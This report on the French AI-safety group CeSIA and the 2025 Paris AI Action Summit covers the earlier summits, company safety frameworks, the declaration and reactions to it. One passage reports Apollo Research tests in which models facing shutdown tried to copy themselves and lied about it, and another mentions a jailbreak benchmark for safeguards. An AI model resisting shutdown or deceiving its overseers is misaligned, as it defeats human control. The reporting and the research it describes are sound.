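# CeSIA's assessment of the 2025 Paris AI Action Summit

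## The AI summits before Paris, and who CeSIA is

The AI Action Summit brought governments, companies, researchers and civil-society groups to Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with France and India as co-chairs. It was the third in a series of international AI summits. The United Kingdom hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, on the dangers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at the time. South Korea and the UK co-hosted the second in Seoul in May 2024. The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), or French Center for AI Safety, is a small Paris non-profit that works on the dangers of frontier AI through research, training and policy. Its staff helped prepare the Paris summit and afterwards publicly assessed the result.

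Any assessment of the Paris summit is partly a comparison with what governments and companies had promised at the two earlier summits. Some of those promises were due in Paris, so it matters what they were and how firm.

### What governments agreed at Bletchley

The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States, China, France and India, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, begins with the benefits of AI and with familiar risks such as bias, breaches of privacy and deceptive content. It then turns to frontier AI, in stark language for a diplomatic document: "There is potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". It attributes that harm to the models' most significant capabilities, which it describes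 as poorly understood and hard to predict.

The signatories were concerned about deliberate harm through misuse, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and added that frontier systems might amplify disinformation. They also warned of unintentional harm from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a cautious way of saying that a system might pursue something its developers and users do not want. Researchers call the extreme case loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human control and people cannot readily regain control.

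The governments committed to little at Bletchley. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, and each would develop policies suited to its own circumstances. They assigned frontier developers "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including testing, but only encouraged them to be open about their plans. They also asked one another to consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation. They expected to continue the work at "future international AI Safety Summits", a name that France later changed.

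A day after the declaration, the UK government announced in *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) that it had commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair a review of the research on frontier AI. The review may be the summit's most durable product, though it does not appear in the declaration. The countries at Bletchley agreed to support it, and their representatives would sit on an advisory panel. Its remit was deliberately limited to summarising existing research, without making policy recommendations.

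An interim version of the International AI Safety Report came out before the Seoul summit, and the full report followed on 29 January 2025, twelve days before Paris. According to the UK government's *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit* (2025), 100 experts contributed, nominated by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. Clara Chappaz, then the French minister for AI, welcomed the report and expected it to inform the discussions in Paris. Delegates therefore had a recent scientific account of the risks, but recommending what to do about them was outside the report's mandate.

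### What Seoul added

The summits' agenda had already widened to include innovation by the Seoul summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, about nine months before Paris. In Seoul, leaders of ten countries and the EU declared that safety, innovation and inclusivity were "interrelated goals" (*The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024, Australian government edition).

The Seoul texts were more specific about safety than the Bletchley Declaration, though. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU described two abilities that could make a model a severe risk: giving meaningful help to non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for instance by deceiving people, getting around safeguards or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers to define the thresholds at which such risks become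 severe, and hoped to have proposals before the summit in France. China, which had joined the Bletchley Declaration, signed neither Seoul text. Chinese officials attended in person, however, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024).

The companies' promises were even more specific. On the first day of the Seoul summit, the British and Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Zhipu from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. AGORA's copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has eight numbered paragraphs, the first four of which together describe a procedure.

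A company first assesses a model's risks before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. It considers what the model can do, where people will use it and how well the safeguards work. It then sets thresholds, the levels at which it would consider a severe risk intolerable unless reduced. It has to explain how it chose them, give examples, and monitor how close its models are to crossing them. Next it describes how it will keep risk below the thresholds, such as by changing a model's behaviour or protecting its weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) from theft. If a model still reaches a threshold, the company continues only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. The signatories committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard is enough.

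In the remaining paragraphs, the companies promised to keep improving the procedure, give it staff and resources, report publicly on how they carry it out, and explain what part outsiders play in checking it. The last two promises leave them wide discretion. A company may withhold commercially sensitive information if it considers the harm from disclosure disproportionate to the public benefit. It must also explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part, which means it need not involve any.

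Each company was to publish a safety framework, a document showing how it handles severe risks, by the Paris summit. That deadline gave the summit a purpose before anyone had written its programme.

In the UK government's press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Beth Barnes, founder of the model-testing non-profit METR, welcomed the thresholds as "red lines". But each company sets its own thresholds, decides whether its own model has crossed them and applies its own remedy, with input from its home government "as appropriate". In the same release, Bengio welcomed the commitments but said other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them. Later evidence supports his reservation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks and found a median of about 18%, with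 wording so vague that it was hard to tell whether a company had kept its commitments.

### The AI safety institutes

Governments also set up AI safety institutes, state-backed bodies that evaluate advanced models and study their risks. TIME reported that the British and American governments announced the first two at the time of the Bletchley summit, to gain the technical means to test frontier models. In Seoul, leaders signed a statement of intent to cooperate on safety science, and on 21 November 2024 institutes and offices from nine countries and the European Commission launched a joint network in San Francisco. The Government of Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) lists France among the founding members. The French government created its own institute, INESIA, only days before the Paris summit by grouping several existing public bodies under one name,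 including the national testing laboratory LNE (2025).

All of this was voluntary. The Bletchley and Seoul declarations carry no penalties, the companies signed what were called "voluntary commitments", and the British institute could test an unreleased model only if the developer gave it access. Four major developers agreed at Bletchley to open their systems for testing before release, but by late April 2024 three of them had yet to give the institute access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

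The earlier summits had made no rules that could be repealed, which complicates any complaint about the Paris summit. But promises of this kind depend almost entirely on governments continuing to ask about them, which they do at summits.

### CeSIA and its work

CeSIA grew out of EffiSciences, a French organisation concerned with research on catastrophic risks. *Announcing CeSIA*, the founders' launch announcement of late 2024, dates its creation to March of that year, but their appeal on Manifund, a funding platform for charitable projects, gives May. The founders believed that many developers and policymakers, and most of the population, were oblivious to AI's potentially catastrophic risks, and that technical solutions would get stuck if policymakers and the public did not understand the problem. They saw AI safety as fundamentally a coordination problem, and set out to foster "a culture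 of AI safety" in France and Europe.

At launch CeSIA had eight employees, three freelancers and a number of volunteers. The first-year budget in the Manifund appeal was $338,000, mostly for salaries. Apart from some European Commission money for training camps, the funders CeSIA names are mainly philanthropic, including Longview Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. CeSIA therefore had little commercial interest in how the summit turned out, but it was not neutral, since its founders started from the view that advanced AI could be catastrophic.

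Teaching was the oldest of the group's four areas of work. Members created ML4Good, a ten-day bootcamp in technical AI safety that others have since repeated in several countries. They also taught an accredited course at two leading French institutions, ENS Ulm and ENS Paris-Saclay, and were turning the course into a textbook.

CeSIA's main technical research project was BELLS, a benchmark for the safeguards placed around a language model, such as filters meant to catch misuse. The researchers tested these safeguards against jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules. Every safeguard detected fewer than 34.2% of the jailbreaks in at least one set. CeSIA drew the policy lesson that evaluations and safeguards "are not ready yet".

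CeSIA's public outreach included work with nine French YouTubers, one of whose videos passed three million views. It also included a newspaper article, supported by Bengio, on the urgent need to define red lines. A red line here is a use or behaviour of AI that an agreement would prohibit outright, which is much stronger than a threshold a company sets for itself.

CeSIA's fourth area, governance, was the most closely connected to the summit. CeSIA held round tables with the OECD, Mistral AI and French regulators, advised the government on a national body for evaluating AI, and contributed to the Code of Practice for applying the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models. It also responded to the summit's expert consultation, and by its own count the final report to the organisers cited its response 11 times. During the summit, it ran an official side event on the safety institutes, announced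 in Sorbonne University's *Enabling Evidence-Based Policymaking on AI Risks* (2025).

That is a lot of activity for eleven paid people. On the Manifund page, the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda asked whether such a small, new group risked taking on too much. Co-founder Florent Berthet agreed that it might have to narrow its work, and added that it had not yet done policy advocacy as such. CeSIA was therefore new to summit advocacy, the attempt to influence what governments and companies agree at such meetings, and its first big opportunity was only months away.

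Charbel-Raphaël Segerie co-founded CeSIA and is its executive director. According to his CV, he ran the AI safety unit at EffiSciences from 2022 to 2024, founded ML4Good, teaches the ENS course and has been an OECD expert on AI since 2024. He later started the Global Call for AI Red Lines.

### Why the host country mattered

A host government shapes a summit's programme and leads the work on its closing text, and the French government's interests diverged from the Bletchley agenda. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) described France's rallying call as an "open" innovation ecosystem, in which American technology giants could not shut out challengers. Mistral, whose strategy prominently features open-source models, was the company most likely to benefit. CeSIA saw the same policy as dangerous. Once a developer releases a model for anyone to download and modify, it loses much of its control over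 what others do with it, and CeSIA's founders worried about misuse by many scattered actors and about future systems that might replicate on their own.

France had already acted on these interests in Brussels. According to *From Safety To Action* (Neuillé, 2025), France, Germany and Italy tried to loosen the EU's AI Act during the negotiations, arguing that it could kill Mistral and other promising European companies. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, of the foreign-policy institute IFRI, said that France "wanted to protect this French nugget".

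The people in charge gave CeSIA further cause for concern. Lucie Philippon's *Introduction to French AI Policy* (2024) describes a government committee on generative AI whose members included Yann LeCun of Meta and Arthur Mensch of Mistral, both sceptical of catastrophic risk. The committee's March 2024 report compared fears about AI to the exaggerated fears people once had about electricity and trains. Anne Bouverot, the committee's co-chair, became the summit's main organiser. Philippon was a CeSIA collaborator and had also worked with the French government on AI governance, so her account is informed but partisan. It describes CeSIA as the only organisation in France with a strong focus on reducing AI risk, although PauseAI France, a campaign group, was forming at about the same time.

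Philippon also suggested that France took these risks less seriously than Britain because barely anybody had tried to present the safety side of the debate there. If that was right, a small group in Paris with access to officials could make a real difference. CeSIA's founders seem to have reasoned similarly. In their Manifund appeal, they warned that if they failed, France might adopt "positions that undermine international coordination efforts".

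The theory is convenient for an advocacy group, and it probably explains only part of the French position. France had signed the Bletchley Declaration, which included a sentence on catastrophic harm, and both Seoul texts. In May 2024, as Neuillé notes, it also issued a joint declaration with China that addressed safety and existential risks from AI. So French officials had encountered the argument, at least on paper. The record on Mistral suggests that they also had economic reasons not to base the agenda on it, and better information alone would not have removed those reasons.

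## What the Paris summit changed: the programme and the final declaration

Britain called its 2023 meeting the AI Safety Summit, but France named the third meeting the AI Action Summit. In *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, Laura Caroli took "action" to mean the adoption of AI. She described the main themes as innovation and investment, culture, environmental sustainability and wider access to the technology.

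The event was also much bigger. The British had capped attendance at 100 people from about 30 countries, while more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries came to Paris, including several dozen heads of state. Caroli thought this size made agreement much harder but helped France attract money and interest.

The organisers divided the programme into five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. The chair of the French parliament's foreign affairs committee listed them five days before the opening (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 31*, 2025). Safety came under trust in AI, and the agenda did not mention loss of control. Sessions ran in parallel, and about a hundred other events took place during the surrounding week, including scientific days at Saclay and a business day at Station F, a Paris start-up campus.

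Closing the first day, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private French and foreign investment in France over the coming years, much of it for data centres (Macron, 2025, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*). He offered investors 35 sites and plentiful nuclear electricity ("plug, baby, plug"), and promised simpler rules and faster permits. He also promised to protect copyright, children and human creativity, but did not mention catastrophic risks. The heads of state were to discuss regulation the next day. According to Stieffatre, in *AI summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress*, Macron also called for a "framework of trust" to protect privacy and prevent the use of AI for mass control.

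### The organisers' reasons

Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy for the summit, said she was broadening the conversation. She thought Bletchley had taken place at the height of the excitement over generative AI, in "a bit of a science fiction moment", and that public debate had since moved on to effects people could already see. Some researchers had previously criticised Bletchley for letting speculative dangers draw attention away from bias and disinformation, and Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute, who attended, objected to its focus on existential risk.

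The organisers also wanted more people to have a say. In the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, they reported involving more than 700 people in five working groups and consulting 800 companies and civil-society organisations. Respondents around the world had told them that they did not want to be passive consumers of AI, a concern that a summit of 30 countries with advanced AI industries could hardly have addressed.

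Bouverot also told the deputies of the Assemblée nationale that the summit had a clear economic aim, which was to put France and Europe on the world map of AI. She said France was betting on open-source models and its own talent to achieve this.

Her most contentious claim was about loss of control. "There's no evidence of that risk today," she said in an interview shortly before the summit. This was defensible if she meant that no AI system had yet escaped its developers for good, but "no evidence" was too strong, because there was some evidence about what models might attempt. In December 2024 the testing group Apollo Research put leading models in a fictional scenario in which they faced shutdown. Some tried to copy themselves to another server, and sometimes lied about it when the researchers asked. The scenario was artificial and the attempts failed, so the tests did not show that a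 model could escape.

Bouverot and Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the International AI Safety Report, disagreed about how much governments need to know before they act. Bouverot wanted to work from whatever scientific consensus existed, while Bengio argued that the possible harm was severe enough to justify precautions before scientists agreed.

Bouverot also argued that companies had already made many commitments. She preferred to make these compatible with one another and with existing regulation rather than ask for new ones. That position was reasonable as long as the companies were keeping their commitments.

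### What the companies had published by the deadline

The 16 companies that signed in Seoul had until the summit to publish their safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks in March, a month after the deadline. Two were from Magic and Nvidia, which were not among the original 16. The other ten were from Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI, though xAI's was only a draft.

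IBM and Samsung had published similar documents, but METR did not count them. METR's later list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists IBM's document as a summary of its existing practices and Samsung's as a framework for AI on its devices. Inflection AI, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu and Mistral AI, France's best-known AI developer, had no framework by the summit deadline and still had none on the later list.

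The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, applied a stricter test by asking whether each company had done everything it promised. On 19 February, it reported that ten of the 16 had not, including Meta, xAI and Mistral (The Midas Project, 2025). Six companies received an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, summarised the same tracker as six companies in full compliance, four in partial compliance and six falling short. The grades are one group's opinion, but the number of F's matches the number of signatories for which METR counted no framework.

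The core of the Seoul text was a promise to stop when safeguards fell short, but not every company with a framework had set out when it would do so. By METR's comparison, eight of the ten original signatories with frameworks had set capability thresholds, and only six had stated conditions for halting development. Some wording was also loose. Meta, for example, promised to secure its most dangerous models "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable".

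SaferAI's researchers later found the same weakness in more detail in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that adopted every leading practice its competitors already used would have scored 54%. Plans for loss of control were especially thin and mostly described research still to be done.

Companies have since weakened some of these promises. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that even the leaders in safety practice were retreating from earlier commitments, and ranked Mistral last of nine developers. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development. The institute campaigns for stricter control of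 AI, but SaferAI's researchers had also already seen companies weaken some commitments without clear justification.

In Paris, hardly anyone asked the companies about any of this in public. In *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary for the British defence institute RUSI, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet wrote that the summit programme left out any follow-up with the companies on their frameworks. Campos works at SaferAI and had an interest in the subject, but CSIS gave a similar account, reporting that none of the firms presented a framework and that they showed new products instead. Bouverot's case for relying on existing commitments depended on someone checking them, and the summit was the natural place to do it.

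### What the declaration contains on safety

The AI Action Summit's closing text, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), has six numbered paragraphs. A footnote limits it to civilian uses of AI, in line with the earlier summits.

In paragraph 1, the signatories link the summit to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and give three principles for their work: science, solutions and policy standards. By "solutions" they mainly mean open AI models, which CeSIA's founders considered a source of danger. Paragraph 2 is about diversity and help for developing countries, and includes "safe" and "secure" in a list of desirable qualities with "ethical" and "human-centric".

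Paragraph 3, the longest, lists six priorities, including narrower digital divides, less concentrated markets and AI that is "safe, secure and trustworthy", followed by three sets of actions. Nine countries, among them France, India, Germany and Kenya, launched a platform for public-interest AI. The signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use and recognised the need for a network of observatories on its effects on jobs. None of this concerns dangerous capabilities in frontier models. The closest item is "audit", one of about eight areas in which the platform would offer support.

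In paragraph 4, on governance, the signatories call for a "global reflection" on subjects including safety, human rights, consumer protection and intellectual property. They also reaffirm their commitment to two planned UN bodies, a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an independent scientific panel.

Only paragraph 5, which has three sentences, is mainly about safety. The signatories first state that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety". They then commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their part in international cooperation on AI safety, and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". Finally, they promise to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity" and to continue work on transparency. In the technology industry, "trust and safety" usually means dealing with abuse and harmful content on online platforms, and the paragraph's last sentence fits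 that narrower meaning better than the one used at Bletchley.

Paragraph 6 lists upcoming meetings where the signatories intend to follow up, including a summit in Kigali, a UNESCO forum on AI ethics and the World AI Conference.

The Paris declaration differs most from Bletchley's in the risks that signatories were willing to name. The word "risks" appears once in the Paris text, in reference to information integrity. The signatories also raised concerns such as inequality and market concentration, but they did not mention weapons, or the cyberattacks, control problems and catastrophic harm that governments had warned of at Bletchley.

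The gap between the two summits is smaller on obligations, because Bletchley imposed none. Governments there did at least assign frontier developers a particular responsibility for safety. The Paris signatories asked nothing of developers and noted their voluntary commitments without asking whether the companies had kept them.

The plan for follow-up also changed. The declaration does not include the thresholds for severe risk that ministers in Seoul had hoped to propose before Paris, or a date for reviewing the companies' frameworks. The signatories also did not name the next summit. India was expected to host it, but some European officials told CSIS they were considering asking for an end to the summits.

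The Paris signatories did not withdraw anything governments had previously agreed. China, which had not joined the Seoul texts, joined a statement commending the Seoul summit. This was a small gain for the earlier process, though the commendation did not commit anyone to continuing it.

The declaration does not mention the International AI Safety Report, although the report's interim version had been public for months. The only scientific body the declaration mentions is the planned UN panel.

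### The draft and the final text

The drafters had settled the declaration's wording on safety before the leaders met. A week before the summit, the AI policy newsletter Transformer published a full draft dated 30 January, one day after the International AI Safety Report came out. The article, *Leaked*, also included sharp criticism from safety advocates.

Paragraph 5 of the declaration is the same, word for word, in the draft and the final text. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* called the two versions identical, which is very nearly right. The draft left the number of participating countries blank, and the published version has a few footnotes.

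A copy that circulated in Brussels shows that some wording outside the safety paragraph changed. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), dated 7 February, refers in one sentence of paragraph 4 to a "mapping" of AI governance. The final version instead takes note of discussions in international forums. The safety paragraph in this copy also matches the final version.

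According to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025), all EU delegations had endorsed the statement by the evening of 6 February, four days before the summit opened. The speeches in Paris therefore cannot explain why the statement is weak on safety.

### Who signed

As of 12 February 2025, the declaration had 60 signatories: 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. The Prime Minister of Canada published the list, and CNW (2025) carried it under that date. The official French translation, the AI Action Summit's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), lists the same 60. Twenty-seven of the 58 countries are EU members.

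Other totals come from different dates and ways of counting. The first press version, of 11 February, listed 58 countries but included Estonia twice, so the correct count was 57. Cambodia appeared on the later list, bringing the total to 58. The first version also included 15 organisations, such as UNESCO, the OECD and the AI company Hugging Face. CSIS counted 61 countries and regional blocs, while Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025) reported 61 countries plus the two blocs on 13 February. Neither named the additional signatories. Some governments may have joined late, but only 60 countries and blocs are named.

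By any of these counts, far more governments signed in Paris than at Bletchley. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign.

### Vance's speech and the two refusals

Vice President JD Vance represented the United States at the summit, where he gave his first foreign speech in office. According to CSIS's summary, he said the United States intended to keep its lead in AI and would work with partners on its own terms. He warned that hasty legislation could kill the technology and called on Europe to view AI with optimism. He argued that the EU's Digital Services Act pushed American companies into censorship and that EU data-protection law burdened small firms. He also warned against working with authoritarian regimes that use AI for surveillance and propaganda, hinting at China. He left before European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen spoke.

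Reuters reported that the United States gave no immediate reason for refusing to sign. According to CSIS, the American side reportedly disliked the declaration's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. These objections fit Vance's speech, and none of them concerns the declaration's limited content on safety. An administration hostile to new rules would probably have liked a stronger safety text even less.

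Britain's explanation for not signing is harder to interpret. According to CSIS, a government spokesperson told the Financial Times that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". A spokesperson for Prime Minister Keir Starmer told reporters that Britain would sign only what was in its national interest.

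National security could include the misuse of frontier AI for weapons or cyberattacks, which the British institute studies. In their RUSI commentary, Campos and Touzet suggested that the refusal could show a willingness to defend the Bletchley legacy. But the spokespeople did not mention AI safety, and Britain may instead have wanted to follow the United States. Before the summit Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the British institute, had told Transformer that if the United States declined to sign, Britain should strongly consider doing the same. His advice was not government policy, but because this motive is plausible, the refusal is poor evidence of concern about frontier risks. Britain did join other initiatives at the summit, including a coalition on AI's environmental impact.

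### The safety work that continued

Some safety work took place within the official process. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which took part in the "Trust in AI" track, said the track was meant to improve what the Bletchley and Seoul summits had set up: the network of AI safety institutes, the International AI Safety Report and the companies' commitments. The organisers made room for all three of these, and the network held its second meeting in Paris, but very little of this work reached the declaration.

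France's contribution was INESIA, its new national institute for AI evaluation and security. According to Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025), its members are LNE, the national cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer-science institute Inria and PEReN, a state centre of expertise on digital regulation. The government presented INESIA as a continuation of the Seoul Declaration and a way for France to participate fully in the international network. The economy ministry said that supporting innovation had to go together with anticipating the risks.

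INESIA is the clearest evidence that the French government had not abandoned safety. But it was a modest step, because the government gave it no legal structure of its own and it has to rely on its members' staff and powers.

Safety was actively discussed outside the main programme. CSIS reported that some of the roughly 100 side events dealt with frontier AI and loss of human control, and Bengio seemed to be at all of them, discussing the risks of the most powerful models. CeSIA's session on the safety institutes was also a side event. Campos and Touzet harshly criticised the main programme but saw real progress at the side events in research on managing AI risks. Banners in the main hall read "AI Science, not Science Fiction", while the International AI Safety Report was the subject of a side event.

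China also announced a new body in response to calls for a Chinese AI safety institute, although this body works differently from the British and American institutes. Days after the summit, the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute.

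## What CeSIA said about the Paris summit

A non-exhaustive search in French and English found no statement from February 2025 in which CeSIA, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie or a colleague judged the summit's outcome, though CeSIA very probably commented when it ended. The closest thing from that month is CeSIA's description of its own side event. The earliest verdict found is part of one sentence from spring 2026.

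### The verdict of 2026

CeSIA commented on the summit in a sentence of its newsletter *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l'IA* ("Only 8% of French people want to accelerate AI"), published shortly before a G7 ministerial meeting in Paris on 29 May 2026. It recalled that President Macron had declared at the summit that Europe and France would "accelerate", and added that this had come "without any significant progress on international coordination regarding risks". CeSIA did not compare Paris with Bletchley or Seoul, discuss the Paris declaration, or welcome any part of the summit.

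As a description of the declaration, this is accurate, since the signatories promised nothing new on frontier AI.

The claim is a little harder to apply to the summit as a whole. The network of AI safety institutes met in Paris, and most of the companies that signed the Seoul commitments had published some kind of safety framework. At least one public panel also discussed those commitments. *Voluntary AI Commitments at the Paris AI Action Summit* (2025), a notice from the European think tank interface, describes an hour-long session on 10 February about what the commitments had achieved and how to turn them into real accountability. The speakers included a Japanese vice-minister and Sara Hooker of Cohere, which had signed in Seoul.

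However, a one-hour panel that included one signatory fell far short of governments checking 16 companies' promises. The institutes' meeting continued cooperation that had begun before Paris. CeSIA's use of "significant" allows for modest gains like these, and read that way, its claim is fair.

INESIA was the most obvious thing for CeSIA to welcome, since CeSIA had advised the government on setting up such a body. No public statement from CeSIA welcoming it was found, so it is unclear whether the new institute satisfied CeSIA's founders.

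CeSIA did not directly blame anyone for the lack of progress. The only politicians it mentioned in connection with the push to accelerate were Macron and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, who had announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion of investment in AI. It did not discuss the American role in Paris. After the next summit ended in New Delhi in February 2026, CeSIA's newsletter *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* attributed part of the closing text's weakness to the Trump administration. The newsletter does not mention the Paris summit, so it is not evidence that CeSIA explained both results in the same way.

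CeSIA's 2026 verdict on the summit was part of an argument about democracy. CeSIA cited the summit as an example of a "considerable gap" between public opinion and political action, a conclusion it drew from a poll it had commissioned from OpinionWay. In the poll, 42% of French respondents wanted to slow AI development sharply or pause it. Asked what should guide AI above all, 62% chose safety, rights and ethics, and 21% chose performance and innovation. Three quarters feared losing control of some AI systems, and nearly eight in ten supported international agreements to ban uses and capabilities that threaten human life or fundamental rights.

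The poll does not show that the summit failed. An advocacy group paid for the poll, which measured opinion in 2026, after another year of fast progress in AI. Respondents also had to choose between safety and innovation, which the French government says it can pursue together. But the gap between 8% and 42% is large enough that different wording would probably not reverse it, and it is evidence that Macron's enthusiasm did not simply reflect what French people wanted.

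### The side event at the Sorbonne

CeSIA and Sorbonne University held their official side event, on the role of the AI safety institutes, on 11 February, the second day of the summit. The invitation, CeSIA's *Registation* [sic] (2025), described scientific consensus on the main risks of advanced general-purpose AI as "key" to governing the technology properly. It called the network of safety institutes "uniquely positioned" to build that consensus internationally and bring it into policy debates, because the institutes combine technical expertise with a connection to government. The session was to cover the network's first results and ways to strengthen the institutes' role in supporting research.

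The invitation was cautious. It does not mention red lines or catastrophe, and it pairs "mitigating risks" with "unlocking opportunities", which would have suited the summit's hosts. It also suited Anne Bouverot's preference for working from scientific consensus. If governments will act only on a consensus, safety advocates have good reason to help produce one, though it may come too late to prevent the harm.

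It is not clear who came. Sorbonne University announced the British institute as a participant, along with specialists in AI governance, and listed INESIA and the EU's AI Office as "subject to change". In his CV, Segerie (2026) names the research organisation GovAI (Centre for the Governance of AI), METR and the UN as guests, but none of the three public bodies that the university had listed. They may have attended anyway, since a CV is a list of highlights, but no participant list or account of the discussion turned up to confirm this or to show whether the session brought anyone closer to a consensus.

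The event came too late to influence the declaration, but CeSIA had also tried to reach policymakers earlier. Segerie's CV lists, under the summit, a symposium on AI safety with keynotes by Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The symposium must have taken place some time before the summit, since CeSIA's founders described it as recent in their late 2024 launch announcement. Segerie also lists a contribution to an India–France round table on AI policy at Sciences Po, a university in Paris.

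### The disappointed

Others who worried about advanced AI were much more outspoken than CeSIA was in its surviving sentence. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, said the declaration "completely ignores the scientific and political consensus" on the risks of smarter-than-human AI, according to Knott's university slides, *Paris AI Summit summary*. CSIS reported that his institute had urged countries not to sign.

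Tegmark was right about the omission, but "consensus" is too strong a word. The Bletchley Declaration supports him on political consensus, but the International AI Safety Report records wide disagreement among experts about how likely loss of control is.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the summit a missed opportunity. So did Bengio, who said the science required world leaders to take major risks "much more seriously", according to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025). Experts at the summit used the same phrase in Davies' *'Devoid of any meaning'* (Euronews, 2025). They did not all mean the same thing by it. Amodei wanted more urgency about AI's risks, but also about its economic effects and about keeping democracies in the lead. That last aim is in tension with a process that had brought China into the discussions.

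Transformer accused Macron, the host, of turning a safety summit into a showcase for French technology companies and endlessly promoting Mistral. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went furthest, describing the meeting in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit* as "centrally coordination against AI Safety". That is hard to reconcile with the summit's declaration, which commends the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their work on safety, so neglect would be a more accurate charge.

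The United States may share the responsibility. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* cites a report in The Times that the American side wanted no mention of existential risk. The safety paragraph had reached its final form by the draft of 30 January, ten days after President Trump took office. American officials would have had only those ten days to get it weakened, though they could also have discouraged anyone from strengthening it afterwards. But France led the drafting and had its own reasons for playing down catastrophic risk, so American pressure is at most part of the explanation.

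The American and British refusals to sign also divided people who cared about safety. The forecaster Peter Wildeford was glad of them. In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, he also regretted that the organisers had sidelined the International AI Safety Report, but applauded the companies' new commitments. Torchio (2025), in *The Paris Summit*, a commentary for the European Policy Centre, thought the refusals suggested that the two governments' own thinking about safety had changed. Torchio's reading of the American refusal fits better with what Vice President Vance said in Paris.

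### The satisfied

The favourable verdicts mostly judged the summit by other standards. In *Quelle energie a l'AI Action Summit !* (2025), the French AI industry association Hub France IA concluded that the overall assessment could only be positive, because the programme was so rich and gave researchers, start-ups and large companies real visibility. The association also thought international governance of AI was inevitable in the long run and that many participating countries wanted it, but admitted it was hard to set up in a polarised world. A later public report on France's AI strategy, posted on the government information site Vie publique, refers in a heading to the summit's "succès" in confirming France's leading role internationally.

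None of this contradicts CeSIA, because a summit can raise a country's standing and host a week of good events without advancing coordination on risks. Rebecca Finlay, head of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together technology companies and civil society, came close to saying this when she told Axios that the right people were having the right conversations, even if the official actions produced no tangible progress. John McDermid, a safety engineer at the University of York who spoke on the panel about voluntary commitments, was also fairly positive. He concluded in *AI Action Summit shows safe AI is a global problem* (McDermid, 2025) that safety "in all its forms" is a global challenge.

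A more serious disagreement comes from people who saw the move away from catastrophic risk as an achievement. An article from eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade, acknowledged that the modest declaration and the two refusals could look like a diplomatic failure, but called the summit a success that brought "much-needed clarity" to the debate. It presented the end of Bletchley's focus on risk as a rebalancing towards innovation and the public good.

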